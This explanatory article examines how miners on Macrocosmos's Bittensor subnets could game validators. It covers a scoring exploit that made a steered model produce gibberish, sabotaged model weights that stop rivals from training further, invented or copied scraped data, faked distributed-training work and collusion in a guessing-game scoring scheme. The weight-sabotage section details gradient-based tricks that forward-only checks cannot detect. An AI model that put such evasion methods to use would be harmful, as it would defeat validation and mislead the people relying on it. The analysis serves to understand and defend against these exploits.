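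Testing on fresh data stops miners from preparing for particular texts or conditions, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the scoring rule. In Text Clustering, a standard chain of software tools produced the "correct" topics, and a miner's program scored well if its groups matched those topics. If the tools put unrelated posts together, a program had to make the same mistake to get full marks, even when the posts were new. Macrocosmos labelled the paper titles with the same tools and deliberately ignored the archive's own subject categories, which could have served as an independent check.

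Miners could exploit the scoring in the Aurelius Steering competition, which has since ended. They submitted a set of numbers that pushed a language model towards a concept, such as birthday cake, and software measured how often the concept appeared in the model's answers. A strong enough push made the model produce gibberish about the concept, which the software still counted. New prompts did not prevent this, because the gibberish did not depend on the prompt. Macrocosmos had to change the scoring so that the same model, without the push, judged each answer, and incoherent answers earned nothing. The judge also wrongly rejected about 15–20% of the model's ordinary answers.

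In version 0.7.1 of the peg-fitting competition, a ring could not rest on top of a peg, so no controller could complete a stack by its own actions on any board. Macrocosmos fixed this in the next version and later made stacking the most valuable step. On version 0.7.3, which also added other difficulties, the best of the old controllers completed 15 of 132 stacks, and its score fell from 0.490 to 0.213.

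## What validators could not check: damaged weights, fake data and collusion

Subnet 9's validators tested only how well a model predicted text, not whether rivals who downloaded it could train it further. A miner could therefore damage its model's weights to prevent further training without hurting its own score. Macrocosmos had made every paid model public so that nobody could build up a private lead, but a miner could still get that lead by publishing a model nobody could improve.

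### Models that rivals could not train further

Training adjusts each model weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training achieves nothing if the gradients are close to zero, and a single step can wreck the model if they are enormous. Macrocosmos and colleagues described a way to cause each problem.

According to Macrocosmos and colleagues, a miner shrinks the weights before a normalization layer by orders of magnitude so that their gradients become vanishingly small too. The layer brings the numbers passing through it back to a standard size, so the predictions hardly change.

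That seems to be the wrong way round. If multiplying the weights $W$ by a constant $c$ never changes the loss $L$, then

$$\nabla L(cW) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(W),$$

so weights a thousand times smaller have gradients a thousand times larger. To get tiny gradients, a miner would have to make the weights bigger. Shrinking them would still disrupt training, because an ordinary training step would be huge compared with the weights.

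A miner makes gradients explode by greatly magnifying the weights of rarely active neurons in the last layers. The model's predictions get slightly worse, but once a rival resumes training the model, very large gradients flow back through the network.

Validators cannot detect either trick by measuring perplexity, because they only run the model forwards, from text to predictions, and never compute a gradient. Two models that make the same predictions get the same perplexity, even if one fails when trained. The check for repetitive text has the same limitation. Magnified neurons raise perplexity slightly, but only on text that activates them.

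A validator could have trained each model for a few steps and rejected any whose loss jumped or didn't change, but this takes more memory and time than scoring. Macrocosmos and colleagues instead relied on monitoring and red-teaming (attacking their own system to find its weaknesses). They did not say whether they had caught anyone.

There is better evidence that miners were using tricks of some kind. On 31 October 2024 Macrocosmos published a post about subnet 9 called "Monsters, vampires, and X-rays". In the subtitle, it promised to reveal "the ghoulish, trick-or-treat tactics miners are incorporating" into the subnet. This refers to tactics miners were actually using, but neither the title nor the subtitle names one, so they do not show that damaged weights were among them.

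### Invented and copied posts on subnet 13

A miner on subnet 13 can invent posts instead of scraping them. The main safeguard is the credibility score, which Macrocosmos calculates as a moving average of the share of a miner's data, in bytes, that passes validators' checks.

The exponent of 2.5 on credibility is what makes padding unprofitable. Suppose a miner adds invented posts until they make up a share $f$ of its data, and its raw score grows in line with the total. If validators recognise every fake they sample, credibility settles at $1-f$, and the final score changes by a factor of

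$$\frac{(1-f)^{2.5}}{1-f} = (1-f)^{1.5}.$$

With 10% fakes, the miner loses about 15% of its score. If the exponent were 1, padding would not lower the score. A small amount of padding raises the score if validators catch fewer than 40% of the fakes they sample.

Copied posts need a separate rule, because a copy of a real post passes the comparison with X or Reddit. Macrocosmos says it rewards data that other miners do not already hold, and its formula counts only "effective scorable bytes". The incentive page does not specify how much duplication reduces the reward.

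Macrocosmos's release notes for the subnet's code, from February to April 2025, record several gaps in the checks, some of them in live requests, where a customer asks for posts on a topic and miners answer at once. From 27 February validators sent each request to five miners instead of one and compared the responses, apparently by how much data each miner returned. They checked the posts themselves only in 5% of cases or when the responses disagreed. A miner lost 0.01 to 0.05 of credibility for bad data, which lowered its score by 2.5% to 12% if it had full credibility. Five miners who all returned a plausible number of invented posts would usually have gone undetected. Macrocosmos made this harder by picking the five from different accounts, though one person can own several accounts.

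A miner could also return nothing, which would pass a check for false data. From 3 March, when miners reported no results, validators looked for posts themselves and penalised miners who had missed any. Macrocosmos did not say whether miners had been returning nothing on purpose, and a broken scraper would have produced the same empty answers.

Macrocosmos came closest to naming an exploit in the April notes. On 18 April it added a check on the pictures and videos attached to X posts. The miner had to have media if the validator found any, and the number of items had to match. Neither rule required the items to be the right ones, so a miner could have attached any picture. Four days later Macrocosmos released a change to "prevent potential media content spoofing". The check covered only posts made after 15 May, so Macrocosmos probably fixed this before anyone could profit from it.

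Validators vote with their stake on which topics pay most, so a large validator that also mines could profit by voting for topics it has already collected data on. On 20 February Macrocosmos capped the weight of any single topic label at 5, without giving a reason. The cap would limit this scheme but not prevent it.

### Repeating miners' work on IOTA

On IOTA all miners train parts of the same model, so a miner who returns junk damages everyone's work. In the original design, described in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), a validator picked a miner at random, reran part of its training and compared the results by cosine similarity. This measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction but ignores their size, so a miner who doubled every number would still get a perfect match. According to *Subnet 9 Validating*,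 a Macrocosmos documentation page from the June 2025 launch, the validator then also compared its own copy of the model weights with the miner's. Checking one miner could take up to an hour.

Validators could not watch every miner, but miners did not know when a validator was watching. A miner earned credit only for intervals that a validator had checked, so a miner that faked half its intervals would lose half its pay on average. Faking would be worthwhile only if honest training cost more than it earned.

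The check required miners to train in exactly the prescribed way, because otherwise the validator could not reproduce their results. Quinque and colleagues acknowledged that the design gave miners no room to improve the algorithm. The old contest had paid for better ways to train a model, whereas IOTA mostly buys computing power.

Miners also average their model weights with one another at regular intervals, and a cheat could corrupt the average. Quinque and colleagues split the weights into as many pieces as there are pairs of miners on a layer, and had both miners in each pair average the same piece. If their results differ, at least one of them is wrong. Two colluders can agree on a false average only for the piece they share, so 10 colluders among 50 miners could falsify 45 of 1,225 pieces, or under 4%, without their results differing. This check confirms that miners did the averaging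 correctly, but not that the weights they averaged came from real training.

To detect miners who harm the model, the same paper proposed CLASP, which sends each piece of text through a random chain of miners and records the loss. A miner whose chains keep producing high losses is probably doing something wrong. In a simulation with five layers of five miners, the bad ones stood out. But Quinque and colleagues assumed that a bad miner raised the average loss from 4.5 to 4.95, when ordinary losses varied by only 0.2. A miner who misbehaved only occasionally would be much harder to detect. The team left CLASP out of the first release, and it is not among the checks that Macrocosmos listed in November 2026.

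By then Macrocosmos had changed the scoring. It describes tests that check whether a miner's output is consistent over time, matches that of other miners on the same layer and has the expected "energy and structure", and whether it shows signs of repetition or shortcuts. The energy test should catch the doubled numbers that cosine similarity misses. Comparing miners with each other is a weaker safeguard, because an honest miner would look wrong on a layer where most of the others colluded.

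Macrocosmos now scores only the forward pass, in which a miner turns its input into output for the next layer. It doesn't score the backward pass, which produces the gradients and normally takes about twice as much computation. This resembles the gap that let damaged models through on the old subnet 9. Unless some other check covers the gradients, a miner could do only the forward pass, about a third of the work, and fake the rest. Macrocosmos can remove a miner by hand or ban all of an operator's miners at once, but only after someone notices the cheating.

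In the old winner-takes-all contest, a successful trick could win almost the whole prize, while on IOTA it earns only a share, in proportion to the work faked. But cheats can now earn more by running extra accounts. A second-placed model used to earn almost nothing, whereas every IOTA account that passes the checks earns something, so a cheap way to fake training is worth repeating on as many accounts as possible.

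Macrocosmos and colleagues had also argued in 2024 that winner-takes-all discouraged cabals, since a leader who already received everything gained nothing by cooperating. But the leader and its closest rivals could still agree to stop improving and share the prize. Such an agreement is easier to keep in a small group, and Crucible Labs counted only six miners on the subnet in December 2024. Miners still have a reason to collude under IOTA, where those in a training run split a fixed allocation according to their shares of the total score. If they all did half as much work, they would earn the same at lower cost, but any miner who broke the agreement and worked harder would gain a larger share.

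Validators across Bittensor can also cheat, by copying other validators' scores instead of evaluating miners. Because the chain rewards validators for staying close to the consensus, a copier earns about as much as an honest validator without the cost of testing. On IOTA, at least in the 2025 design, validators sent their results to a central server and all reported the same pooled scores. Macrocosmos presented this as a guarantee that validators would agree, but it also means that, on the chain, a validator who spent an hour checking a miner looks the same as one who only downloaded the scores.

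### A guessing game in place of a score

Validators can't check an essay's quality the way they check other work, by repeating a computation or scraping a post again. Macrocosmos tried having miners judge one another on subnet 1, which was then a text-generation subnet. It introduced the idea in a March 2025 post and returned to it that August in a post on "Apex 3.0". Macrocosmos' *Language Models*, a list of its posts, includes both.

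Quinque and colleagues set out the full scheme, Generative Adversarial Mining, in January 2026. A validator poses a question, and a coin toss decides whether a validator or a miner answers it. Other miners then guess which it was. Each round is worth one point in total. With $N$ guessers, each correct one gets $1/N$ of the point and the answerer gets the rest, so the answerer earns more when fewer guessers are right. If seven out of ten guess correctly, each of the seven gets 0.1 and the answerer gets 0.3. Macrocosmos burns any points that a validator wins.

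On subnet 1, nobody had to define a good answer, because miners earn more if their answers pass for a validator's. Validators had more time than miners and could search the web and run code repeatedly, so miners had to find faster ways to produce equally good answers.

The game rewards miners for answering like validators, not for answering well. If validators always write long introductions, miners should too. Quinque and colleagues criticised other scoring methods for not letting miners go beyond the state of the art, but under this one, a miner whose answer is clearly better than the validators' reveals that it is a miner and loses points.

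Macrocosmos has apparently stopped using the guessing game on subnet 1. The TAO Daily reported the launch of Apex as a competition platform on 6 December 2025, five weeks before the date on the paper. In November 2026 Macrocosmos asked Apex's customers to define "better" and turned the answer into a scoring function, a step the guessing game was meant to avoid. Quinque and colleagues also reported a version of the game on subnet 34, where miners make and detect AI-generated images and videos.

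### Whether a cabal can last

Quinque and colleagues also claimed that stable cabals are impossible in this game. In their model, a cabal is a fraction $k$ of the miners who tell one another which answers they wrote. Each miner has a classifier, a program that correctly identifies the source of an answer with probability $p$. When no member wrote an answer, the cabal's estimate of the probability that it came from a validator rises from 1/2 to $1/(2-k)$.

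They concluded that sharing this information makes members' guesses more accurate, but that outsiders benefit even more, so members will leave. An independent check of the algebra, using the paper's own assumptions, gives a different result. The paper correctly finds that a member is right with probability

$$p_V = \frac{p}{1-k(1-p)} \quad\text{or}\quad p_M = \frac{p(1-k)}{1-kp}$$

when the classifier predicts "validator" or "miner" respectively. It then averages the two according to how often validators and miners really write the answers. But these are probabilities for each prediction, so the weights should be how often the classifier makes each prediction:

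$$\frac{1-k(1-p)}{2-k}\,p_V+\frac{1-kp}{2-k}\,p_M=\frac{p+p(1-k)}{2-k}=p.$$

So a member who follows the classifier is no more accurate on these answers than before. With $p=0.6$ and half the miners colluding, the paper's formula gives 64%, but the true figure is 60%, because the classifier is right 60% of the time on both kinds of answer, whatever the mix.

Members can do better by ignoring the classifier and always guessing "validator" when none of them wrote the answer. This helps only if

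$$k > 2-\frac{1}{p}.$$

The cabal needs 89% of the miners at $p=0.9$, a third at 0.6, and only 8% at 0.52. As miners get better at imitating validators, which is the aim of the game, $p$ approaches one half and a smaller cabal can rig it. If the classifier outputs a confidence score, even smaller cabals might gain a little by changing their guesses in close cases.

Below the threshold, cabal members and outsiders earn the same in a large population, so nobody gains by leaving. A state with no cabal is therefore not the only equilibrium, as Quinque and colleagues had claimed.

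Above the threshold, their conclusion holds for independent miners, but their argument is incomplete. They showed that outsiders earn more than members, but a member deciding whether to leave needs to compare its pay now with its pay after leaving. If $p=0.6$ and half the miners form a cabal, members earn 0.85 and outsiders earn 0.95, on a scale where perfect guessing alone earns 1. Without a cabal, everyone earns 0.80. One departure barely changes a large cabal, so a member who leaves can expect about 0.95 and is better off leaving.

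This does not apply to one person who owns all the accounts in the cabal. An account that stops sharing information earns more only because the owner's other accounts start misjudging its answers, and the owner's total falls. Dissolving the cabal would cut the average from 0.85 to 0.80. On a subnet with 256 miners, this owner would need 128 accounts. Because miners are anonymous, validators could not easily tell them from accounts held by 128 different people.
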